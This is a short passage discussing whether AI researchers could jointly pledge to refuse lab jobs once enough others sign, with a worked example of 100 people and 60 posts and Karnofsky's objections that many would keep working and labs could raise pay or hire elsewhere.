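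Researchers who fear acting alone could each promise to refuse only if enough others do. In the example with 100 people and 60 posts, the promise might take effect once 50 people had signed. Nobody would give up a job for nothing, and the labs would be left with 10 empty posts.

Such a promise would work only if enough qualified people wanted to slow down. Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone in AI would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If 70 of the 100 people want to carry on, the labs can fill all 60 posts even if the other 30 refuse. The labs could also raise pay to get people to break their promise, or train more researchers. Chinese labs could carry on with their own staff.
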